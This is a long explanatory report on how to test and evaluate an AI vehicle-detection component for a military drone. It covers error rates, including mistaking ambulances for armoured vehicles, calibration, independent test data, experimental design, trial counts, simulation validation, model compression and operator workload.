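A single false-positive rate doesn't distinguish between mistaking a shed for an armoured vehicle and mistaking an ambulance for one. Suppose 100 of the 19,900 other objects are ambulances, and the model reports 40 of them as armoured vehicles. If it also reports 358 of the remaining 19,800 objects, its overall false-positive rate is still 2 percent and its precision is still 19.3 percent. Neither number shows that the drone marks two in five ambulances as targets. This error is plausible because some armies build ambulances on the same hull as their armoured carriers. The programme therefore needs a separate limit on the false-positive rate for ambulances. It could set that limit at zero, but no finite number of trials can prove a rate of zero.

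Developers sometimes combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model with recall of 0.95 and precision of 0.60 has an F1 score of 0.74. A model with recall of 0.60 and precision of 0.95 has the same score but misses eight times as many tanks. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that decision makers usually prefer one model over another even when their F1 scores are equal, and advises testers to check that the model's training and assessment reflect what troops care about.

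### Calibrating the confidence scores

To choose a score threshold well, engineers need to know what the scores mean. An operator who sees 0.9 beside a box will probably read it as a 90 percent chance that the object is an armoured vehicle. That reading is correct only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of objects scored near 0.9 are armoured vehicles.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model's scores match how often its reports are correct. To check, testers sort the reports into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its reports that were correct. If 200 reports of armoured vehicles score about 0.9 and only 120 are correct, the scores in that band are about 30 percentage points too high. A model can fail this check even if it scores every tank higher than every truck.

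Calibration also depends on how common the targets are. On the balanced test set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a target. Because targets and other objects are equally common there, those odds reflect only the object's appearance. On the road, the odds before considering appearance are 1 to 199. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4 percent. Even a score of 0.99 means only a 33 percent chance. This assumes that tanks and trucks look the same in both places, which favors the model.

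Engineers can correct the scores in software if they know the ratio of targets to other objects, but that ratio changes when a quiet road becomes the route of an armoured attack. Commanders need corrected scores to set sensible rules. A commander who will accept nine false alerts for each tank found wants to see every object with at least a 10 percent chance of being a target. The same commander might demand 99 percent before letting a weapon fire without another look. Neither rule works if an object displayed with a score of 0.9 has only a 4 percent chance of being a target. Operators who notice that most high-scoring reports are wrong may also start dismissing the correct ones.

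An operator can ask a vision-language model how confident it is, but the model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so testers have to check the percentage against known targets too.

### Why good component scores may not help the platoon

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warns that technical measures of a module or system "may not correlate directly to operational performance". The report gives this as a reason to keep revising the measures, not as an experimental result. The drone example shows three ways it can happen. The five armoured vehicles the model misses may include the air-defence vehicle that later shoots the drone down. A tank the model finds only once the tank is on the bridge counts the same towards recall as one it finds two kilometres away. The 95 vehicles it finds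 may also be mostly tanks in open fields, which the operator would have spotted without help.

A model with lower recall could therefore be more useful if it found vehicles earlier or found the ones people tend to miss. *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, from the test office DOT&E, cautions that poorly chosen measures can produce results irrelevant to mission effectiveness, even when they come directly from a programme's key performance parameters, its most important formal requirements.

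CNAS recommends that programme offices talk to testers and operators early and keep revising the measures as the system and the mission develop. This matters more for a learned component than for most equipment, because developers may retrain the model until it reaches the required figures. If the requirement is average recall, they have little reason to improve performance on the few hard cases that matter for saving the bridge. But a programme office in trouble could also use revisions to lower the pass mark, so the measures should be open to change during development and fixed before anyone sees the final test results.

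Component measures are still useful because they help explain mission failures. If a column gets past the platoon, testers can use the records to find out whether the model missed it, the operator rejected it or the weapon failed. To do this, they must know the model is there and have access to its outputs. CNAS wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI that is hard to assure, so that users and testers don't face "hidden AI". The department's guidebook acknowledges that the government sometimes can't run the model separately, in which case testers have to look for its typical failures in the behaviour of the whole system.

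### Good enough, or better than the alternative?

A component can meet well-chosen pass marks even when a cheaper, narrower model would do better. Suppose the drone carries a vision-language model with the recall of 0.95 and false-positive rate of 0.02 used above. For less money, the programme could have bought a narrow detector with a recall of 0.96 and a false-positive rate of 0.005. Both meet the programme's original pass marks, but on the road the narrow detector would produce about 100 false reports instead of 398. Real models might differ in the other direction, but the programme won't find out unless it tests both.

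There is a good case for leaving the choice to the company and judging only the outcome. The department's guidebook says of AI in general that it "is a design choice and should not be an explicit capability requirement". The army says what should happen to the tanks and trucks, and engineers decide how to make it happen. A rule that named a type of model could soon be out of date. Outcome-based requirements also allow trade-offs, since a component that falls slightly short on one measure may make up for it on another and still let the platoon hold the bridge.

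The guidebook also objects to comparative requirements because they are hard to test. If a detector must find targets "as well as humans", testers need to know whether that means the best human or the average one, and whether typical or worst performance counts. Human performance varies from day to day, and a model's performance can change sharply with small changes in conditions. A field comparison also needs more equipment, troops and range time.

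Militaries buy new equipment to improve on what the troops could have had otherwise, and the case for a mandatory baseline starts from that purpose. DOT&E's *Baseline Evaluation* recommends comparing a unit that has the new system with a unit that has the old one, as well as checking the new system against its requirements. In one Apache trial, crews in the older helicopter couldn't complete a mission at high altitude in hot, windy conditions, while crews in the new version completed it with power to spare. The advice comes from an older guidebook on test plans, which a 2024 manual has replaced.

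The same guidance has a Navy example closer to a perception component. To test a replacement guidance section for a heavyweight torpedo, the Navy ran the old and new versions through identical scenarios in a simulation that included the real hardware. It then fired a limited number of torpedoes in the water to check the simulation. This gave the Navy a large, controlled comparison without many live shots. Testers could do much the same with two vehicle detectors by giving them the same recorded drone video.

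The AI manual mentions a related method, differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar implementations and treat disagreements as signs of a fault. If the narrow detector reports a tank and the vision-language model reports a tractor, a tester should check the image. Differential testing finds faults but doesn't by itself show which model is better, and it won't reveal a camouflaged tank that both models miss. The manual lists it only as an example of a modern technique, so programmes don't have to use it or compare their model with a cheaper one. The manual also excludes generative AI, so what it says about differential testing doesn't apply to a vision-language model that writes out its answers.

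The arguments against comparison are strongest for human baselines and expensive field trials. They are much weaker for two models tested on the same recorded video, because testers know what each object is and can apply the same measures to both. A programme that proposes a general-purpose model for a narrow perception task should be required to compare it with a narrow detector, early enough to change the design. The programme would have to pay for a competent detector, possibly including new labelled images, but it needs labelled video to test its own model anyway. The test agency should choose the baseline, because a company could easily pick a weak one. The model should still have to meet the pass marks, since it can beat a poor alternative and still mark ambulances as targets.

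## Choosing the test data, the conditions and the number of trials

A detector might find 98 percent of the armoured vehicles in one collection of video and 60 percent in another. Before judging a model against its pass marks, testers have to decide which video to use, which conditions the video must cover and how many vehicles it must contain. They also have to withhold some of the video from the company that built the model.

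### Four data sets and who holds them

The Department of Defense's AI manual divides a component's data into four sets.

| Data set | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer adjusts the model's weights on it | The developer, with access for the testers |
| Validation | The developer checks progress and chooses settings, such as the number of layers | The developer, with access for the testers |
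| Test | Both sides measure the finished model in the same way | The developer and the testers |
| Independent test | The testers measure the model on data its developer has never seen | The testers, with help from a "trusted agent" |

"Validation" here means a check during development, not of a whole system. A developer might train 30 versions of a detector with different settings and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. That score is partly luck, so it is poor evidence of how the model will perform on other data. The test set gives a fairer measure because the developer should use it only after training ends. But a developer who has the test images can still study the failures and train another version to fix them.

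The manual requires the independent set to have "no common instance" with the other three. The set must also represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as defence planning scenarios, and allow for faulty inputs. For the drone, these could be frames scrambled by a weak radio link.

The source of this set matters, as does who holds it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 percent of the training data for testing, part of which may go to outside testers. Suppose a company films one training area for a week in June and sets aside every fifth image. No image appears in more than one set, but all the sets show the same trucks in the same fields in the same light. The manual doesn't define "instance", so the company could argue that it has met the rule. Testers get better evidence if they keep each flight,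 site and vehicle within a single set, and better still if they film their own test images.

The programme manager, together with the test agency, appoints the trusted agent, who helps develop and maintain the test sets. The manual doesn't specify who qualifies, so a test agency would be wise to insist on someone who doesn't depend on the programme for future work.

Information can also leak through the scores. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its detector, each with a true recall of 94 percent, and the testers run them all on the same 300 vehicles. If the versions made unrelated errors, the best would typically score between 96 and 97 percent by luck and clear the 95 percent pass mark. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, and the new examples also help with this problem if the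 testers judge the final version on them.

### Why the independent set needs unfamiliar examples

The independent test set has to include some examples that resemble the training data (in-distribution) and some that don't (out-of-distribution), because the enemy won't limit itself to the conditions the company filmed.

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that performed badly on unfamiliar data (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then used data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent, and he blamed the training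 data.

This is a general's spoken summary, and the article doesn't give the number of images or explain how the confidence was measured. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which change reduced performance the most. Military Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy in real conditions, although Simpson had described a switch between data sources, not a field trial. The example is still useful because testers who used only the first sensor's data would have missed the problem.

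The manual doesn't fix the share of unfamiliar examples, and that share can decide whether a model passes. A detector might find 97 percent of vehicles in familiar scenes and 70 percent in unfamiliar ones. It would pass with an overall recall of 95.7 percent if 5 percent of the test vehicles were in unfamiliar scenes, but fail with 91.6 percent if 20 percent were. Testers should therefore report recall separately for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, and combine the two figures only if they have grounds for estimating how often the drone will meet each kind.

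### When the vendor does not disclose its training data

Someone has to see both sets to check that they have no example in common, which is one reason testers need contractual access to the developer's data. They can then find exact copies in minutes by computing a digital fingerprint of each file. A cropped or recompressed copy has a different fingerprint, so they also need software that looks for similar pictures, and people to check the matches.

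A test agency can't check that its test data are separate from the training data if the vendor keeps the training data secret, as developers of vision-language models often do. If the agency collects photographs of tanks from news sites, for example, it can't rule out that the model trained on the same photographs. Many narrow detectors have a milder version of this problem because their developers started from weights that someone else had trained on public images.

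Researchers have this problem too. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models to look for patterns in the errors of image classifiers. Three of their four image collections came from public sources, and they acknowledge the models may have trained on those images. They could rule this out only for the fourth, which comes from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. STORE's partners filmed vehicles at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway, from drones and from the ground, in snow and in rain. The researchers took 1,813 images of objects from 80 of these unpublished videos. This avoids overlap with the models' training data, but the images come from only two places.

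A model that should fail a test can pass it if the test data overlap with the training data. If the passing mark is a recall of 95 percent, and the model finds all of the half of the test vehicles that were in the training data, it needs to find only 90 percent of the rest to pass. In combat, where every vehicle is new, the model's recall would be 90 percent.

The best remedy is to film new video after the developer has frozen the model, and never publish the video. The testers also need to run the model on their own computers. If it runs on the vendor's servers, every test sends the vendor a copy of the images, and the testers have to trust the vendor to delete them. In that case, they should use each image in only one test.

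Recording new video keeps copies of the training data out of the test set, but it doesn't show testers which conditions the training data covered. If they don't know whether that data included snow at dusk, they can't say whether such scenes are unfamiliar to the model. They can still require the model to perform in those conditions, because the mission, rather than the vendor's data, determines the drone's operating envelope.

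### Choosing the conditions

Even a short list of conditions produces many combinations. If the testers pick three kinds of light, three heights, three backgrounds and three kinds of concealment for the drone, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, combinations. Adding three kinds of weather would make 243.

In a designed experiment, testers choose the combinations in advance so they can separate the effects of the factors. If they flew every midday trial over open fields and every dusk trial over villages, they couldn't tell whether poor results came from the light or the buildings. The plan below avoids this with nine drone flights, each over the same mix of tanks, armoured carriers, trucks and ambulances.

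| Flight | Light | Height | Background | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First light | 100 m | Open field | None |
| 2 | First light | 250 m | Tree line | Net |
| 3 | First light | 400 m | Village | Smoke |
| 4 | Midday | 100 m | Tree line | Smoke |
| 5 | Midday | 250 m | Village | None |
| 6 | Midday | 400 m | Open field | Net |
| 7 | Dusk | 100 m | Village | Net |
| 8 | Dusk | 250 m | Open field | Smoke |
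| 9 | Dusk | 400 m | Tree line | None |

The three dusk flights include each height, background and kind of concealment once, and so do the three midday flights, so testers can compare average recall at dusk and at midday without giving either an easier set of conditions. They should also spread the flights over several days, or a change in the weather could be mistaken for an effect of height.

The plan is also a small example of combinatorial testing, a method of choosing tests to cover the ways that conditions interact. Every possible pair of conditions, such as dusk with a net or a village with smoke, occurs on exactly one flight. The nine flights cover all 54 pairs, but only a ninth of the full combinations and 36 of the 108 possible sets of three conditions. For example, the drone never looks for a netted vehicle at dusk from 400 metres.

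The testers may find a failure in nine flights without being able to tell what caused it. If the model misses most of the vehicles on flight 7, the cause could be the combination of dusk and nets, but this was also the only dusk flight over a village and the only dusk flight at 100 metres. To check, the testers would have to fly again at dusk with nets, over another background and at another height.

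The same counting can show how far a test goes beyond the training data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines two measures. For a data set D, Dᵗ is the set of all combinations of t conditions that occur in it, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations. Coverage is the share of the valid combinations that the data contain:

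coverage = |Dᵗ| ÷ |Uᵗ|

The second measure compares training data S with test data T. It is the share of the test combinations that are missing from the training data:

difference = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| ÷ |Tᵗ|

A difference of 0 means that the training data contain every combination in the test, and 1 means that they contain none. If the company's training video has every pair in the nine-flight plan except those with dusk or smoke, it lacks 17 of the 54 pairs, and the difference is 0.31. Neither 0 nor 1 is ideal for an independent test set that should mix familiar and unfamiliar combinations. The AI manual includes measures of this general kind in its examples of ways to judge whether a test is adequate.

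The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report by a group of universities for the Pentagon's test office, describes a software tool called CODEX, which calculates both measures and plots how a model performs on each combination. Its code began as a proof of concept for Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video with machine learning. CODEX's developers found that performance varied more on test samples with combinations missing from the training data than on samples with familiar ones. Results on familiar combinations are therefore a poor guide to results on missing ones, even if average performance is no lower.

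The Acquisition Innovation Research Center also explains why a method from ordinary software testing doesn't transfer easily. A software tester can write down a combination of inputs and run it, but a drone tester who writes down "dusk, 400 metres, smoke" still has to find or film such a scene. The method also needs separate categories, and it's not obvious where dusk ends or whether 250 metres should count as high. It covers only the factors on the list, so if the model fails on vehicles with muddy number plates and the list omits mud, testers will discover the failure only by accident.

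Testers can leave the conditions for some flights undecided until they have seen early results. The research centre recommends such adaptive designs for electronic warfare systems, where range time is scarce and testers need to learn as much as possible from each test point. For the drone, this would mean extra flights in the conditions where misses are most common. Because those conditions would then be overrepresented, a simple average of all the flights would make the model appear worse than it would be on a normal mission. Testers therefore need to weight the results for each condition by how often the drone is likely to encounter it.

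### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model succeeds on each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. The probability that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. Testers want n to be large enough that a model no better than R would rarely get through without a failure. If they accept a probability of 1 − C for that, where C is their confidence level, then Rⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

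n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, rounding up, the formula gives these numbers:

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

In a test with 59 armoured vehicles, the model must find all 59 to show with 95 percent confidence that its recall is at least 95 percent. This confidence level means that a model with a recall of 95 percent or less would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that a particular model that passed is good enough.

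A test that allows no misses also rejects many good models. A model with a true recall of 99 percent has only a 55 percent chance of finding all 59 vehicles. By running more trials, testers could allow one miss in 93 or two in 124 at the same confidence. The 124-trial test would raise the good model's chance of passing to about 87 percent. Testers need to choose the rule before the first flight, because adding trials each time the model misses a vehicle makes an inadequate model more likely to pass.

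The number of trials needed grows quickly as the acceptable error rate falls. To keep wrongful attacks within the programme's limit, the drone needed a false-positive rate of about 0.0009. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3,300 trucks, sheds and other objects without a single false report. To show that the model mistakes fewer than 1 percent of ambulances for armoured vehicles, the testers need 299 ambulances and no mistakes. An army that can spare three ambulances for the test may drive each one past the drone 100 times, but repeated passes by one ambulance provide less evidence than single passes by the same number of different ambulances.

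The rule also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Fifty-nine successes spread over the nine flights support a claim about average performance across those conditions. A separate claim for each of the 81 combinations would require 4,779 vehicles (59 × 81). No programme is likely to pay for that in the field, so testers have to choose the few combinations that matter most and accept weaker evidence about the rest.

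### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 trials

Consecutive video frames are not independent trials. A drone recording at 30 frames a second captures 500 frames in about 17 seconds, but if the model misses a truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, because the truck, the light and any smear on the lens are the same.

Statisticians describe this with a within-flight correlation, ρ, which measures how closely the results of two frames from the same flight tend to agree, beyond what chance would produce. If each flight supplies m frames and there are N frames in all, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. Dividing N by that factor gives the effective number of trials:

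effective trials = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test has 20 flights with 500 frames each, and outcomes within a flight have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1, or 50.9. The 10,000 frames then provide about as much information as 196 independent ones. If the model made no errors, counting every frame as an independent trial would imply a success rate of at least 99.97 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 196 trials, the lower bound is about 98.5 percent, which allows a failure rate 50 times as high.

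Longer flights hardly help, because 20 flights with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 20 ÷ 0.1, or 200, independent trials, however many frames the testers record. Adding flights helps much more, since 40 flights with 250 frames each are equivalent to about 386. The tracker in the drone example gives one result per vehicle, which removes much of the repetition, but vehicles on the same flight still share the same weather and camera.

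Testers have to estimate the correlation from test results, but they can't do so if the model makes no errors. They can then use earlier trials in which it did make errors, or assume a high value to be cautious. At a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames would be equivalent to only 40 independent trials.

One image collection used by Alblas and colleagues shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on the recording. It contains 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. A classifier was right on 81 percent of the images from the first video, 45 percent from the second and 88 percent from the third, differences the researchers attribute to video quality. Its overall accuracy was about 78 percent. If the images were 289 independent trials, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, but the accuracy on two of the three videos falls outside that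 range. For predicting accuracy on a fourth video, the sample size is closer to three than to 289.

### What simulation adds and how testers validate it

A simulator can produce far more test conditions than an army can cover in live flights. It can put a tank under a camouflage net in every village on a map, at every hour of the day, and label each image automatically. It can also generate scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a column under artillery fire. The Department of Defense's AI manual tells testers to combine live trials with simulation to explore more of the operating envelope and study failures safely.

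Testers must first establish that the simulator is good enough, in three steps. Verification checks that the programmers built the simulator they meant to build. Validation checks how closely it matches the real world for the intended use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use, so a simulator accredited for flight control still needs a separate accreditation for testing the camera. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the rules for simulations in operational tests and replaced a series of memoranda from the test office, DOT&E. Older DOT&E guidance requires the operational test agency to do its own assessment, rather than rely only on the manufacturer's word, and to get DOT&E's agreement to its plan.

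Images that look realistic to people can still mislead a model, which may rely on texture or noise details that people ignore. One way to validate a simulated camera is to compare how a model performs on simulated and real images. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compares the statistical distributions of a perception model's performance, so nobody has to rebuild each real scene in the simulator. It notes that models often perform significantly differently on synthetic images than on real ones.

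*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) proposes a stricter check, which generates a synthetic counterpart for each labelled real image and tests whether the model gives the same output for both. Matching the images matters because averages can agree by accident. Suppose a detector finds 180 of 200 vehicles in real video and 180 of 200 in the simulated copies. If it misses the same 20 vehicles in both, the simulator is a good guide to the detector's failures. If only two of the 20 are the same, about as many as chance would produce, the simulator predicts the average but not which vehicles the detector will miss.

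Simulation would be most valuable in conditions that testers can't stage, but it is also hardest to validate there because they have no real results to compare it with. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025), which its developmental and operational testing offices produced together, covers the validation of simulations. The department's AI guidebook says such validation methods can help when live data are few, but can't validate a simulation in conditions where there are no live data and the system may behave in a highly nonlinear way. Many learned components can behave this way. If testers have real video with light smoke but none with heavy smoke, a simulator that is accurate for light smoke may still be wrong about heavy smoke.

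According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, the most faithful simulations run the weapon's actual software on its intended processors in real time. A model that has 50 milliseconds to process each frame in flight may behave differently on a large computer where it can take a second. The government therefore needs both the rights to the software and people who can run it.

Detailed simulations are expensive, and testers can save money by using crude ones first. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried this on the vision system of a simulated self-driving car. After each test, its method selected the next one by weighing the cost against how much the result would reduce uncertainty about whether the system met its requirements. It reached the target level of certainty after 17 tests at a total cost of 1.61 units, compared with 10 tests and 4.34 units using only the most detailed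 simulation, and 12 tests and 3.07 units picking tests at random. The saving of about 63 percent over using only the most detailed simulation is in estimated computing cost, and all the tests were simulations. The method requires an estimate of how likely each kind of simulation is to reflect real performance. If testers set that estimate too high for the crude simulations, they will become confident too soon. The centre says the method still needs a trial on a realistic weapons purchase.

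Simulation can also show how ageing equipment affects a model. In another project, the centre built a virtual camera and detector, then damaged pixels, dimmed the image and changed the resolution. Detection performance changed even though the classifier software stayed the same. The centre hasn't yet calibrated the virtual camera against a real one, so testers can use it to help choose what to test but not to predict how a particular drone will perform.

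### Searching the errors for patterns

Test plans and simulators cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. After a test, analysts can search the errors for conditions that nobody listed, but this is slow by hand. Alblas and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried to speed up the search by using vision-language models as tools for the analyst. The system under test was a separate image classifier or, in one case, a vision-language model acting as a classifier.

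The method has five steps. The researchers first run the classifier on test images and record which answers are right. They then use a vision-language model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. For each class, such as poodles, they average the embeddings of all its images and subtract that average from each one. This should remove most of what makes the image a poodle and leave the surroundings, such as snow or a sofa. A clustering program then groups the resulting embeddings. Finally, a second vision-language model describes what ten images from each group have in common, in at most five words.

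The researchers began with dogs because the internet has plenty of pictures of them. Their classifier recognised breeds with 90 percent accuracy on 887 test images. The method found nine groups with recognisable themes, including puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs in snow, but left 469 images, or 53 percent, ungrouped. Accuracy was 96 percent for dogs on grass and 71 percent, or ten of 14 images, for a group with blurry images and cluttered backgrounds. With nine groups, one this small could score that badly by chance.

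They then damaged every test image with motion blur, artificial snow or rain, or blacked-out areas. Accuracy fell from 90 percent to 38 percent. The method sorted the images into three groups: snow and rain, motion blur and one kind of blackout, and almost entirely the other kind of blackout. The descriptions mostly fitted, with terms such as "noise-overlay" and "vertical occlusion", although one group was also labelled "indoor" for no good reason. The method can therefore detect strong, artificial damage in familiar kinds of pictures, though it doesn't always separate one kind of damage from another.

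The grouping method did worse on military vehicles. On the 289 images from Ukraine, the groups largely matched the three source videos. One group of 57 images came almost entirely from the poor-quality second video, and the classifier was right on only 44 percent of them. The group's description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", didn't mention the poor quality. An analyst could have learned more by sorting the results by file name, and the researchers acknowledge that the existing metadata held the same information. When they combined 2,197 images from all three military collections, most of the 22 groups contained images from only one collection.

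The researchers suggest two reasons. Vision-language models are trained on fewer images of military vehicles than of dogs, and the vehicles tend to appear in similar surroundings, so subtracting the average vehicle also removes some of the background. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Another problem with the Ukraine test is that the same model classified the vehicles and produced the embeddings. If it couldn't distinguish two vehicles, its embeddings were also poorly suited to explaining why it had confused them.

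Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method isn't ready to replace human analysts but could help them decide where to look. A test team might use it to notice that many of the missed vehicles are beside water, a condition the original test plan did not include. The team would then need to film more vehicles beside water and measure recall on the new footage, because any large collection of errors contains some coincidental patterns.

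## Testing the component inside the weapon, with operators and an opponent

A model that passes on recorded video still has to work on a drone, with a soldier at the controls and an enemy trying to hide. Under the Department of Defense's AI manual, an operational test "may include" trials of the model by itself but "must include" trials of the model together with the rest of the weapon and its operators. Doing both, in steps, makes sense because a failed mission alone doesn't show which part was at fault.

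| Step | What testers record | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone on a test computer | Boxes, scores and verdicts for every image | Weak detection in some conditions, a badly set threshold |
| Model on the drone's own processor | The same outputs for the same images, time per frame, temperature | Accuracy lost in compression or conversion, delay |
| Drone in a mix of live and simulated trials | Raw video, messages between components, true vehicle positions | Sensor mismatch, poor hand-over from detector to tracker |
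| Mission with troops and an opposing force | All of the above, plus operators' actions, shots and results | Late or ignored reports, overloaded operators, successful deception |

The first step produces reference results for the later steps, and those results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. The AI manual notes that training on the same data can produce a different model each time, so a developer who retrains the detector needs new reference results, even if nothing else has changed.

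### Fitting the model onto the drone

Engineers usually train a model on large computers and then shrink it to fit a small processor. One common method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A detector with 20 million weights takes up 80 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 20 megabytes at 8 bits. The engineers choose a step size s and replace each weight w with the nearest multiple of it:

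w′ = s × round(w ÷ s)

Eight bits allow 256 values, so for weights between −1 and 1 the step is about 0.008, and rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004. But each output depends on millions of weights, so together these changes may move a distant vehicle's score from just above the threshold to just below it. Engineers may also have to convert the model to run on a different kind of chip, whose software may resize images or round numbers differently.

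The AI manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing and converting a model, but the paragraph containing that instruction sets no limit on how much performance may be lost. Testers can measure the loss by running both versions on the same images and comparing the results vehicle by vehicle. Suppose the original model finds 970 of 1,000 armoured vehicles and the compressed one finds 955. Both clear the 95 percent pass mark, but the comparison shows that the compressed model missed 25 vehicles that the original found and found 10 that the original missed. If compression made no real difference to detection, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time, assuming the vehicles are independent trials.

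Matching also shows which vehicles the compressed model no longer detects. Recall might fall from 89 to 80 percent among the 200 vehicles farthest from the camera and rise slightly among the other 800. Overall recall would barely change, but the platoon would get less warning of distant vehicles.

These scores don't measure delay. Suppose the camera sends 30 frames a second and the drone's processor needs 50 milliseconds for each, so it can handle only 20 a second. If the software queues the extra frames, 100 are waiting after ten seconds, and the drone won't process a newly captured frame for another five seconds. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second covers 50 metres in that time. Software that skips frames avoids this backlog but gives the tracker fewer chances to follow each vehicle. Testers should run the processor for as long as a real flight and record the slowest frames as well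 as the average, because many processors slow down when they get hot.

### Camera, detector and tracker

A sensor mismatch occurs when the drone's video differs from the images the model learned from. The training images may have come from a sharper camera, or the drone's software may squeeze a wide picture into a square and make every tank look too narrow. To find the cause, testers can save the raw video during a flight and later run it through the reference model on the ground. If the reference model does well on video that the drone handled badly, the fault lies in the drone's processing. If the reference model also does badly, the testers should look at the camera and the scene.

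The hand-over to the tracker can fail even when the detector and the tracker have each passed their own tests. Many trackers ignore a new box until the detector has found the same object in several frames in a row, which filters out brief false alarms. If the detector finds a vehicle in each frame with probability p, and the tracker needs k detections in a row, the average number of frames before the tracker accepts the vehicle is:

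(1 − pᵏ) ÷ ((1 − p)pᵏ)

If the component reports a vehicle only after detecting it in three consecutive frames, at 20 frames a second, it takes about 0.2 seconds on average to report a vehicle that it detects in 90 percent of frames. The average rises to 0.7 seconds at 50 percent and about 2.6 seconds at 30 percent. These averages assume that misses are independent, but real misses come in runs, so some vehicles take much longer. If testers count only whether the component eventually reports each vehicle, all of these cases can get the same score.

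Some hand-over faults are ordinary programming errors. If the detector gives positions in an image 640 pixels wide and the tracker is set for 1,280, the tracker places every vehicle at half its true distance from the left edge. If the tracker receives the time the detector finished instead of the time the camera took the frame, it will place moving vehicles in the wrong positions.

Testers can find these faults only if they record what the components send each other. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the test office DOT&E, recommends investment in collecting position data and "bus data", the messages that travel between a vehicle's components, on every mission and every range. Testers could then reconstruct what happened and compare it with what the drone reported.

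### Mixing live and simulated trials

Testers can combine real and simulated elements in tests that fall between the laboratory and the full mission. The Pentagon calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real people using real equipment, virtual means real people using simulators, and constructive means a computer simulates both the people and the equipment. For example, an operator might watch video from one real drone while software simulates three more drones and an approaching column.

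Testers can also put the drone's real processor on a bench and feed it simulated video, an arrangement called hardware-in-the-loop. Once they have validated the simulation, they can repeat the same approach to the bridge 50 times and cut the radio link at a different moment each time. In the field, the light and traffic would change between runs.

Ranges may not have enough of this equipment. In its review of test resources, DOT&E recommends that the department invest in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, with hardware-in-the-loop tests under realistic conditions. It also reports that quantifying the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires staff with expertise in software integration and data analytics.

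### A mission with troops

In the final step, ordinary soldiers guard the bridge with the drone while an opposing force tries to cross. Each vehicle carries a position recorder, so the testers know where it was even if nobody saw it. They can then follow every vehicle through the whole chain.

Suppose 100 armoured vehicles approach over many runs. The camera passes over 93 of them, the component reports 84, the operators approve 70 and the weapon hits 63. The requirement is 75 hits. The component finds 90 percent of the vehicles the camera passes over, below its pass mark of 95 percent. The operators approve 83 percent of the correct reports, below the 95 percent the programme assumed when it set that pass mark. Raising only the component's rate to 95 percent would increase the hits to about 66. Raising only the operators' rate to 95 percent would increase them to about 72, and raising both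 would bring them just above 75.

The testers would then look at the 14 correct reports that the operators didn't approve. If most of those reports reached the screen with only a few seconds left to decide, the cause may be a slow tracker, and more operator training won't help much.

This analysis assumes that all 100 vehicles faced the same version of the system. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests. If the company updates the tracker halfway through the trial, testers have only half the evidence for each version. Testers should freeze the configuration for the trial, or at least log the version of every component and analyse the versions separately.

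### Testing the operators

The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes work on small drones with software that points out possible targets to soldiers. The Army hopes this will reduce soldiers' fatigue, improve their awareness of their surroundings and help them make faster, more accurate decisions. Good recall doesn't guarantee any of these benefits, so testers have to measure the software's effects on soldiers as well as its performance.

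Workload is hard to measure well. The AI manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, though elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's acting head writes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. For a drone operator, testers can add a measure that doesn't rely on opinion by sending routine radio calls during the mission and timing the replies. If the average reply takes three seconds without the model's boxes on the screen and eight seconds with them, the boxes are taking up attention that the operator needs for other things.

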